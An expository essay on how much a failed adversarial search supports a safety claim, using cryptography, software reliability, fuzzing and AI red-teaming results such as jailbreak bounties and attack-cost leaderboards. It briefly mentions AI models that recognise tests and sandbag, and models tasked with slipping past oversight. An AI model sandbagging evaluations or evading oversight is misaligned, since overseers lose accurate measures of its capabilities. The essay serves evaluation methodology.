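# When does a strong adversary's failure to find a flaw justify a safety claim?

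## What is inferred when an adversary finds nothing?

A safety claim states that a system has no flaw of a particular kind. Developers of ciphers, software and AI systems often support such a claim by reporting that capable people looked for such a flaw and found none. Cryptographers have argued for decades about how strongly a failed search supports a safety claim, and AI companies now report such searches too.

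Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single technique that would make one of its guarded models answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of them got past all the safeguards, according to the AI news site The Decoder (2025).

The failure of 183 people to find such a technique could mean that none exists, that one exists but takes more than $15,000 worth of someone's time to find, or that they happened to look in the wrong places. The null result (no flaw found) is the same in each case, so choosing between these explanations requires information about how the search went.

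The adversary is the person, team, program or AI model given the task of finding a flaw. A flaw is anything that would make the safety claim false, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to give forbidden answers, or a mathematical shortcut that lets someone decrypt messages without the key. A security claim also needs a threat model, which describes the system access, resources and goals of the attackers the claim covers.

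### The ideal inference

In its cleanest form the reasoning is deductive. Imagine an optimal adversary, one that finds a flaw whenever a flaw exists within the rules of the search. Then:

1. If the system had a flaw within the rules, the optimal adversary would find it.
2. The optimal adversary searched and found none.
3. Therefore the system has no flaw within the rules.

This is modus tollens (if P then Q; not Q; so not P), so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. People reason the same way from a railway timetable. In *Arguing from Ignorance*, Cummings (2020) describes a traveller whose friend wants to know if the Belfast to Dublin train stops at Newry. The timetable lists Dundalk and Drogheda but not Newry. A complete timetable lists every stop, so the traveller can conclude that the train does not stop at Newry.

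For small problems, an optimal adversary is available. Anyone can check whether a four-digit lock opens to a code besides the owner's by trying all 10,000. But a chatbot accepts text, and a hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10<sup>400</sup> sequences. Trial and error can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so the first premise has to be weakened to something like "this adversary would probably have found a flaw if there was one". That probability is the search's detection power, and how much a null result should raise anyone's confidence that there is no flaw depends on it. The 183 outsiders are a poor substitute for an optimal adversary, since HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* records that one team passed every level of a public challenge on a later demonstration version with a single technique.

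### Fallacy or evidence

In an argument from ignorance, someone holds a statement true merely because nobody has proved it false. Logic textbooks have long listed this as a fallacy. *Conceptualizing fallacies* (2002) opens with two such arguments: nobody has proved that God does not exist, so God exists; and nobody has proved that God exists, so God does not. The arguments have the same form, but their conclusions contradict each other. Some philosophers have concluded that the form is worthless. Cummings quotes one, Robinson, who holds that ignorance is a good reason to suspend judgement but no reason to take a side.

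The philosopher Douglas Walton thought this too harsh. *Arguments from Ignorance* (Walton, 1995) collects everyday cases in which people properly draw conclusions from a lack of evidence, alongside abuses such as the Salem witch trials. Walton's scheme, which Hinton (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, runs: if A were true, people would know it; they do not know it; so A is not true. One of Walton's examples is a thorough FBI investigation that finds nothing against a suspect. The inference works there because it rests on positive knowledge that such thorough investigators would have found any evidence that existed. If A is "the system has a flaw", the scheme becomes the ideal inference again, but someone has to defend the first premise, that people would know about a flaw if there were one.

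Hinton reduces the scheme to two questions, whether reliable evidence is in fact missing and whether it would be reasonable to expect such evidence if the statement were true. Most disputes are about the second question, which the scheme itself cannot answer. Hinton also denies that reasoning from a complete list is an argument from ignorance. Someone who reads the full list of World Cup winners and doesn't find Poland knows everything relevant to whether Poland has won. By that standard, inferring that no flaw exists from an optimal adversary's failure to find one is ordinary deduction, and the inference involves ignorance only when a real adversary replaces the optimal one.

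Cummings sets two conditions for drawing a conclusion from an absence of evidence: the body of knowledge must be complete for its domain, and someone competent must have searched it extensively. Her example of an incomplete body of knowledge is the British outbreak of BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in the 1980s. Officials encouraged people to keep eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease passed to humans. A disease of this type incubates for years, so that evidence could not have existed in the early months. To illustrate an inadequate search, she imagines scientists who have blood tests from 10,000 restaurant workers but read only 2,500, all from one part of the city.

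An adversarial search can miss a flaw because the tester didn't try every known attack technique or because the list of known techniques is incomplete. Incompleteness is the harder problem. Even a tester who tries every known technique leaves out an unknown number of attacks, some of which nobody has invented yet.

Even a diligent search that finds nothing may provide no evidence that nothing is there. The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a man who studies sea life with a wide-meshed net, catches no small fish, and concludes that the sea contains none. According to the Law of Likelihood in philosophy, an observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. If every small fish can swim through the mesh, a catch without small fish is certain whether or not the sea contains them, so it favours neither hypothesis. If the mesh stopped half of them, the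 same catch would be weak evidence that the sea contains none.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that an absence counts as evidence when a find was highly expected. Scientists who study the deep past seldom expect to find any particular trace, yet they routinely treat absences as evidence. Brewer argues instead that such appeals are warranted because they give researchers a scaffold for investigating related, auxiliary hypotheses. This is of limited help to anyone deciding whether to release a system, who needs grounds for stopping the search as well as for extending it. But it does suggest that one useful response to a null result is to check auxiliary hypotheses such as "the testers were competent" and "the testers had enough time."

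Walton also counted as an argument from ignorance the rule that someone who does not know whether a gun is loaded should treat it as loaded. Hinton replies that people infer only that the gun might be loaded, and treat it as loaded out of prudence. A regulator can likewise refuse an untested system out of prudence, without evidence of a flaw. The same rule does not let a developer treat a system as safe because it has no known flaws, since wrongly assuming safety is the more dangerous mistake.

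The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst, whose position *Conceptualizing fallacies* compares with Walton's, give the strictest reading of a null result. They hold that when a hypothesis survives an attempt at refutation, we can conclude only that nobody has shown it to be false. Likewise, after a failed attack, it is always fair to report that nobody has shown a flaw. Concluding that there is probably no flaw requires Walton's extra premise, which has several parts.

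### Four conditions on the search

Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, a newsletter on cryptography and computer security, described a contest that could end without a winner even if its target were insecure. He imagines offering $10,000 to the first person who breaks into his home and steals a book from his shelf. Nobody claims the money. Perhaps no skilled burglar heard about the offer, or the skilled ones were busy. Perhaps one failed to get in but worked out how to forge the title to the house. Or perhaps one did get in, looked around, and decided to come back when there was something worth more than $10,000 to steal.

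A null result supports a safety claim only if the adversary is able to find the flaw and is trying to, the search covers the cases that the claim covers, and someone would recognise and report a flaw if it were found. Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a brilliant team has almost no chance of finding a flaw that occurs only on inputs it doesn't search.

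**Ability.** Schneier complains that most public contests to break a cipher kept the algorithm secret, and that most academic cryptanalysts lack the skills to reverse-engineer it. Several secret designs, including the DVD cipher, were broken within months of their disclosure, some after years of wide use. He also asks whether ten people who work 100 hours each have done 1,000 hours of analysis or have all tried the same things. The same question applies to Anthropic's test, in which 183 people spent 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each. Depending on how much their ideas differed, that might amount to one 3,000-hour search or the same two-day search repeated 183 times.

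**Effort.** Schneier calculates that, at $125 an hour, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, which is too little even to dig through the code, and someone else may win the prize anyway. If the adversary is an AI model, it may also hold back on purpose. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call for evaluations that still work when a model can recognise a test and may understate its harmful capabilities (sandbagging).

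In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the text. Nobody won, but cryptographers have since broken FEAL repeatedly, and Schneier reports general agreement that it was badly flawed. The contest supplied only the encrypted text, whereas the methods that broke the cipher generally use messages paired with their encryptions. The unclaimed prize was therefore some evidence that FEAL could withstand attackers who had only encrypted text, but almost none that it could withstand the attackers a cipher faces in practice.

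An adversary may find a flaw that is never reported, counted or made public. *Re* (1998), a reply to Schneier's essay on the cypherpunks mailing list, points out that a person who can break a product may prefer to say nothing until it ships, when the knowledge is worth far more than the prize. Scoring rules can also exclude partial successes. Anthropic counted an attempt as a universal jailbreak only if the model gave detailed answers to all ten questions, so a technique that worked on nine was counted as a failure. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) requires participants in its private programme to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can conclude very little from the lack of public reports.

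### Three things a null result may be asked to support

Stronger claims require stricter conditions. The strongest claim is that no flaw exists, and it has a poor record for the safeguards on current AI models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team, which has tested safeguards with most of the frontier AI companies, found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tried. He also reports that finding them has become much harder.

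A more modest claim is that no attacker can find a flaw for less than a stated cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes this kind of claim. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known attack techniques, ran it against four leading models, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a technique that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58. The toolkit found no such technique for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI put the cost of finding one, if one exists, at more than $14,000. It adds that this is "not a certificate of safety". The figure applies to an attacker who uses this toolkit as FAR.AI did. An expert might pay less, and for some of the models expertise raised the number of successful techniques about tenfold. Even so, other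 people can test and refute a claim that states a cost and a method, unlike a bare report that no flaws were found.

The remaining claim is that failures are rare in ordinary use. The natural evidence for this is a large sample of ordinary use, with no adversary involved. A high cost of finding *any* failure also implies a low everyday failure rate, because if a system failed once in every thousand ordinary requests, an attacker could find a failure by sending a few thousand of them. (FAR.AI's figure does not imply this, since it is the cost of a reusable technique, not of an isolated failure.) But a low everyday rate does not imply a high cost. A safeguard that gives way to one secret phrase would almost never fail in ordinary use, yet anyone who had learned the phrase could defeat it at no cost.

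### Where people rely on the inference

Five settings supply most of the evidence on how well this reasoning works, and the adversary is a different sort of thing in each.

- In **cryptography** the adversary is any attacker with limited computing power, represented in practice by the researchers who study a cipher, and a flaw is a method of breaking it much faster than by trying every key.
- In **adversarial training** developers train a model on inputs built to fool it; the adversary is the program that builds those inputs, and a flaw is an input that still produces the wrong output afterwards.
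- In **red-teaming** the adversary is a group of people, or an automated tool, trying to make a finished system misbehave, and a flaw is a prompt or technique that succeeds.
- In **debate** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, each acting as the other's adversary, and a flaw is a false step in an argument.
- When **a model plays the attacker**, developers instruct an AI system to do harm or slip past oversight under test conditions, and a flaw is any strategy by which it could succeed.

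## How much should a failed search lower the estimated risk?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a system has a flaw even though a search found none. The inputs are the probability of a flaw as judged before the search (the prior) and the search's detection power. The calculation is the same whether the adversary is a cryptographer, a testing program or an AI model.

### Bayes' rule for a null result

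Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its chatbot has a flaw of the kind it worries about. It hires a team that finds 90% of such flaws, and the team finds nothing. This can happen in two ways:

- The chatbot has a flaw and the team missed it. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.
- The chatbot has no flaw, so there was nothing to find. The probability of this is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

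Suppose the probability of a flaw before the search is 0.3, and the team finds 90% of such flaws. The probability that a flaw exists and the team misses it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the probability that there is no flaw is 0.7. After a failed search, the probability of a flaw is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.73, or about 4%. If the team found only half of such flaws, the probability of a missed flaw would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability of a flaw after a failed search would be 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 18%.

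For a prior p and a detection power d, the formula is:

P(flaw, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This calculation is often easier with odds. A probability of 30% is odds of 3 to 7. A null result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding nothing if there is a flaw, divided by the probability of finding nothing if there isn't. Here that is 0.1 ÷ 1, so the odds fall tenfold to 0.3 to 7, which is 4% again. A search that could never have found the flaw has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

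The estimate depends heavily on the prior. Davies's team found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tried, so a prior of 30% looks low for the safeguards on current chatbots. With a prior of 90%, the chance of a flaw is still 47% after the stronger team fails to find one.

If the company hires a second team of the same strength and it also finds nothing, the odds fall tenfold again, and the original 30% risk is down to 0.4%. A third team that also finds nothing takes it to 0.04%. More searches keep lowering the risk at this rate only if each new team still has a 90% chance of finding a flaw that the earlier teams missed.

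### Flaws that every search would miss

Two teams may have read the same papers, use the same tools and write prompts in the same few languages. They will then have a shared blind spot, made up of the flaws that they and any similar team will miss.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that any flaw lies in the shared blind spot, and that each team finds 90% of the flaws outside it. If the chatbot has a flaw, the probability that the first team finds nothing is now 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. That null result lowers the probability of a flaw from 30% to (0.3 × 0.28) ÷ (0.3 × 0.28 + 0.7), which is 0.084 ÷ 0.784, or about 11%. The 0.1 shrinks to 0.01 with a second team and 0.001 with a third, but the 0.2 stays the same. However many teams search, the probability of a flaw never falls below (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), which is 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8%.

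| Searches that found nothing | Chance of a flaw, no blind spot | Chance of a flaw, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| No limit | 0% | 7.9% |

Each null result makes the next search of the same kind less useful. After the first, a flaw that exists has a 71% chance of lying in the blind spot (0.2 ÷ 0.28). The second team therefore has only a 26% chance of finding it, even though it finds 90% of flaws outside the blind spot.

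So after two or three searches, the remaining risk depends almost entirely on the size of the blind spot. With a 5% blind spot the floor would be 2%, and with a 50% blind spot it would be 18%, the same as after a single search by the weaker team. Nobody can measure the blind spot directly, because it consists of flaws that nobody has found. Planting known flaws, which a later section describes, gives a partial check. The company would do better to spend its money on a different kind of search, which might find flaws inside the blind spot, than on a fourth team like the first three.

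### Zero failures in n trials

The example took the detection power as given, but a tester can calculate it for a fixed list of test prompts. If a system fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n independently drawn prompts all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A tester who has seen no failures can then find which values of p would have made that result surprising. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

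This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 for medical statistics. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urge surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations without complications. They state it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has lost none of 100 patients can rule out only death rates above 3%, with 95% confidence.

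Kaur (2026) applies the rule to AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, and the prompts count as independent trials, its rate of harmful answers is below 0.57% (1 in 174) with 95% confidence.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would come out clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% depends on the prior, so it need not be 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that the standard priors meant to assume nothing give conflicting results when the data contain no failures. For example, after 520 clean trials, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1 in 522, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard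 choice, gives 1 in 1,042.

The same paper argues that using the upper bound out of caution can backfire when someone then uses it to make a further decision. Suppose an old safeguard failed in 20 of 1,000 trials and a new one failed in none of 100. The new safeguard's upper bound is 3%, which is higher than the old one's observed failure rate of 2%, so a company that compared these two figures would keep the old safeguard, which is probably worse.

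The rule also requires independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If prompts come in families of size m, and results within a family have correlation ρ, a sample of n prompts counts as n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 150, and the bound would rise to roughly 2%.

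It can even be unclear what counts as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out the share of harmful responses from the card, which is the figure that matters to users.

### Test prompts and attackers' prompts

Even if all 520 prompts are independent, the bound covers only the failure rate on prompts drawn in the same way as the test's. In Kaur's extreme case, the inputs that cause failures are almost absent from the test but make up nearly all the inputs the system receives in use. A test of any size could then find no failures, even though the system would fail on most inputs in use.

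An attacker can bring that case about on purpose. If one prompt in a billion contains the secret phrase that defeats the safeguard in the earlier example, a test with 520 random prompts has about a 1 in 2 million chance of including such a prompt. For an attacker who knows the phrase, the safeguard's failure rate is 100%. The tester's bound of 0.57% is still correct for how often random test prompts succeed, but the rule of three can't show that no reusable jailbreak exists.

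Kaur also measured how far two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 messages that real users sent to chatbots. On one measure of word similarity, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the users' messages. This difference is expected, since lists of harmful requests don't resemble ordinary conversation. A comparison with real attacks would matter more, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

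Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, is an estimate of some underlying quantity that testers have to specify. That quantity depends on what counts as a success, which harmful goals the testers sample from, what the attacker knows and can do, and how the testers combine repeated tries. For example, an attack that works on 1% of tries has a success rate of 1% if each request gets one try, but 39% if each request gets fifty tries and one success is enough. Testers need to specify these details even when the success rate is zero.

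### How well a search separates safe from unsafe systems

In many safety claims, "safe" means that harm is acceptably rare. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses. Under elevated risk, a model gives harmful answers to a fraction p of prompts, and under acceptable risk it does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of n clean, independent prompts is:

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2)]<sup>n</sup>

For 520 prompts and p = 1 in 100, the ratio is 0.07, which would lower a starting 50% probability of elevated risk to 7%. For p = 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability would fall only to 44%. A clean test is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because the test would probably have come out clean under either hypothesis.

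Kaur works out how many clean prompts various conclusions require:

| Conclusion | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
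| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every row in the first column but only the top row in the second. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical limit. At that size, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that in that case developers should stop asking for bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

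How far the odds must fall before a model is approved depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. The regulator should approve the model only if the odds of elevated risk fall by at least a factor of 100, as in the bottom row of the table. That may be impossible if the searches share a blind spot. If any flaw has a 20% chance of lying in it, null results can never lower the odds by more than a factor of 5, however many searches the developer pays for.

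Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean test is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. This is correct but less striking than it sounds. If p is 1 in 100, a model with elevated risk should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, while an acceptable model should give two or three. A single harmful answer is therefore evidence that the model is acceptable, and a clean test is somewhat stronger evidence that it is. This reasoning doesn't apply to the claim that a system has no flaw, because a single confirmed failure refutes that claim.

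A fixed list of prompts is a weak adversary. To cover teams that adapt, Kaur replaces the harm rates with two properties of the search: q<sub>1</sub>, the probability that a whole campaign finds harm in an unsafe system, and q<sub>0</sub>, the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n campaigns that find nothing is [(1 − q<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − q<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>n</sup>. With q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, a single failed campaign lowers the odds by a factor of 9. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. (Kaur chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.)

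Here n is the number of campaigns. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, revising each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial, because if the expert lacks the right idea, all hundred prompts are likely to fail together. A second trial starts again with a different person, or a different random seed for an automated tool, and carries nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to overstate their results by counting each prompt as a trial.

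Suppose each of the 183 participants in Anthropic's test had a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak if one existed. If their chances were independent, there was an 84% chance that at least one of them would find it, and their failure would lower the estimated probability that one exists from 30% to 6%. If they all had the same ideas, the group's chance of finding it was only 1%, and the estimate would hardly change.

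A failed search is weak evidence of safety if the search succeeds almost as often against acceptable systems as against unsafe ones, even if its success rate against unsafe systems is high. Some red teams can get an answer that they score as harmful out of almost any model. If q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>0</sub> are both 0.9, such a team is equally unlikely to fail against either kind of system, so its failure leaves the odds unchanged. If q<sub>1</sub> stays at 0.9 and q<sub>0</sub> is 0.85, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failed campaign with q<sub>0</sub> at 0.1.

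This complication disappears when "safe" means "no flaw at all". A search cannot find a flaw that isn't there, so q<sub>0</sub> is zero if we ignore false alarms. The ratio becomes (1 − q<sub>1</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, the probability that every search misses an existing flaw, as at the start of this section. People judging a claim that no universal jailbreak exists therefore need to know only how likely each search is to find one if it exists. If the claim is that harm is acceptably rare, they also need to know how often the same search would find harm in an acceptable system, which Kaur considers harder to estimate.

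### Limits from software reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software faced the same calculation decades ago, with much lower failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that critical software often needs dependability near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they trace the paper to requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour.

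Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel. Bayes' rule helps little. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate (formally, a flat prior over all rates), ten years without a failure implies only an even chance of getting through the next ten without one.

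Engineers hoped to get around this by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. If failures were independent, two versions that each failed with probability 1 in 100,000 per hour would fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion, and testers would only need to verify the 1 in 100,000 rate for each version. But in experiments, separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Separate teams searching for flaws can share blind spots in the same way.

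*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Estimating what a search has left unseen

The calculations so far use only the fact that a search found no flaw. A search also turns up a great deal of harmless behaviour, which software testers have learned to use. Their main tool is fuzzing, in which a program (the fuzzer) feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest never catches every species, but can use the number of species caught exactly once to estimate how much is missing.

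The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs tested. If the inputs were shuffled, the last one would show something new only if its behaviour appeared nowhere else in the sample. The share of such inputs is therefore a good estimate of the chance for the next input.

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on an image-processing library that many browsers use, counting each distinct path through the program as a behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had seen only 95 paths exactly once, so the chance was about 1 in 1.3 million and the next new path would take about 15 minutes to find. The library never crashed. Since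 a new kind of crash would count as a new behaviour, the chance of one on the next input could be no higher than the chance of a new path.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Böhme offers the method as an answer, arguing that testing can show their absence with a likelihood that testers can estimate. However, that likelihood applies only to the next input, drawn from those this fuzzer can generate. For the crash rate alone, the rule of three would give a tighter upper bound, 3 in 124.8 million. The Good–Turing estimate adds a measure of how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

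Both calculations assume that the search stays the same, but the most effective fuzzers adapt as they go. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations on it. For example, a program might crash if its input begins with a certain four-letter word, which it checks one letter at a time. A random input has a 1 in 456,976 chance of causing the crash. Once the fuzzer finds the first letter, the chance rises to 1 in 17,576, then to 1 in 676 after the second and 1 in 26 after the third. Liyanage (2021) explains in *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* that this adaptation violates the estimate's main assumption, that all inputs are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution.

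In 2018, Böhme reported that the estimates held up well despite this problem. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the estimates systematically and substantially understate the true risk for fuzzers of this kind. An engineer who trusts them may stop a campaign that would have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the desired level of risk.

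The estimate can also be far too high when a single input reaches many new parts of a program at once, as *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows. In the paper's example, the hundredth input enters an unexplored region and raises the number of parts seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of 10.21 of finding something new, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The paper proposes counting the inputs that reached at least one such part instead. There are 3 of these, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth. The related problem of estimating how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach is still unsolved. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes existing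 estimates as sometimes inaccurate and unstable.

Red teams could use the same basic idea. If a team has recorded forty kinds of partial failure and seen thirty of them only once, it has probably missed many others. But people adapt much more than fuzzers do, since they use each partial success to decide what to try next. An estimate of the remaining risk based on the team's record would therefore probably be too low, especially for an attacker who starts from what the team learned.

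Searching for longer helps less than one might expect. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that finding each additional bug in the same amount of time requires exponentially more machines, so a tester might have to double the number of machines for every new bug. They calculated the effect of extra machines by rescaling the timings of real runs, optimistically assuming that machines lose no time coordinating. One explanation is that bugs differ enormously in how hard they are to find, so each doubling brings the next-hardest group within reach, which may contain only one or two bugs.

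Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five critical ones. By their rule, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five more. So once a defender has searched on a large scale, an attacker gains little by searching the same way with a somewhat larger budget. But extra machines do find the *same* bugs much faster. With 512 machines, the fuzzer would need less than a minute to find a set of vulnerabilities that took one machine almost six hours, so a defender who finds a bug but leaves it unfixed has little protection. The rule also applies only to an attacker who uses the same fuzzer, and one with a different method may quickly find bugs that the defender's fuzzer would hardly ever hit.

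## What does a cryptographic security proof say about attackers nobody has met?

Cryptographers want guarantees that also cover untried methods of attack, because an attacker chooses a method after the designer has finished. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, argues that a designer should therefore assume a limit on an attacker's computing power but nothing about the attacker's strategy.

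Guarantees against unknown attackers come from security reductions. A security reduction is a proof that anyone could use a successful attack on a scheme, whatever its method, to solve a problem that people believe is hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attack exists.

### The guessing game

The proof needs an exact definition of a successful attack, and the obvious definitions are too narrow. If an attack succeeds only when it recovers the key, Goldreich points out, a "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged would count as secure. If an attack succeeds only when it recovers the whole message, a cipher could leave the first half readable, encrypt the second half, and still count as secure.

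Cryptographers instead use a game between an attacker and a challenger who operates the cipher. For a cipher that uses each key only once, it goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
2. The challenger picks a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, and gives the attacker its encryption.
3. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so if the attacker is right with probability 1/2 + ε, ε is the attacker's advantage. Against the half-encrypting cipher, an attacker can submit two messages with different first halves and win every time, so ε is 1/2. The attacker chooses the messages because real attackers often already know a lot, for example that a general has sent either "attack" or "defend".

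An attacker with unlimited time could try every key, so the definition covers only efficient attackers. In theoretical work, an attacker is efficient if their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length (polynomial time). Goldreich calls this a convenient convention and says a more precise treatment can replace it with explicit limits. With such limits, a cipher is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps has an advantage above ε.

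### A reduction in full

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that looks random. Two people who share a seed can use the long string to mask a message. The sender flips each bit of the message where the string has a 1 and leaves the other bits alone. The receiver generates the same string and flips the same bits back. Mathematicians write this operation as ⊕, so the encryption of a message m is G(s) ⊕ m, where G is the generator and s is the seed.

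A test of the generator takes a string and returns "generator" or "random". Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns "generator" for the generator's output and for truly random bits. The generator is pseudorandom if no efficient test has more than a tiny advantage.

Now suppose someone has an attacker that wins the guessing game with probability 1/2 + ε. They can build a test from it. Given a string w, the test does the following:

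1. It runs the attacker, which produces two messages, m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub>.
2. It tosses a coin to choose one of them and gives the attacker w ⊕ m<sub>0</sub> or w ⊕ m<sub>1</sub>.
3. It answers "generator" if the attacker guesses correctly, and "random" if not.

If w came from the generator, the attacker is playing the ordinary guessing game. It guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε, so the test answers "generator" with that probability.

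If w is truly random, the attacker receives a truly random string whichever message the test chose, because flipping some bits in a row of fair coin tosses produces another row of fair coin tosses. The string contains no information about the choice, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power guesses correctly exactly half the time, and the test answers "generator" with probability 1/2.

The test's advantage is therefore (1/2 + ε) − 1/2 = ε. The test takes hardly any longer to run than the attacker, since it adds only a coin toss and one round of bit-flipping. So if no efficient test can tell the generator from true randomness with advantage ε, no efficient attacker can win the guessing game with advantage ε.

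The test uses only the attacker's messages and its guess, never its method. The proof therefore covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

### The assumption underneath

Nobody has proved that any generator is pseudorandom. Such a proof would show that P ≠ NP, a major open question in computer science. Damgård writes in *A “proof-reading” of some issues in cryptography* that nobody knows how to prove that any of the concrete problems these reductions rely on is hard enough. People believe these problems are hard mainly because many have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. So the proof replaces one null result (nobody has broken the cipher) with another (nobody has broken the generator).

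For the masking cipher this is a small gain, since the cipher is little more than the generator. The gain is larger when the security of a complicated scheme reduces to a simple problem. Goldreich's example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs exist for hard problems if some processes are easy to run and hard to reverse. That assumption is much easier to believe than the existence of the proofs, which intuition suggests is impossible.

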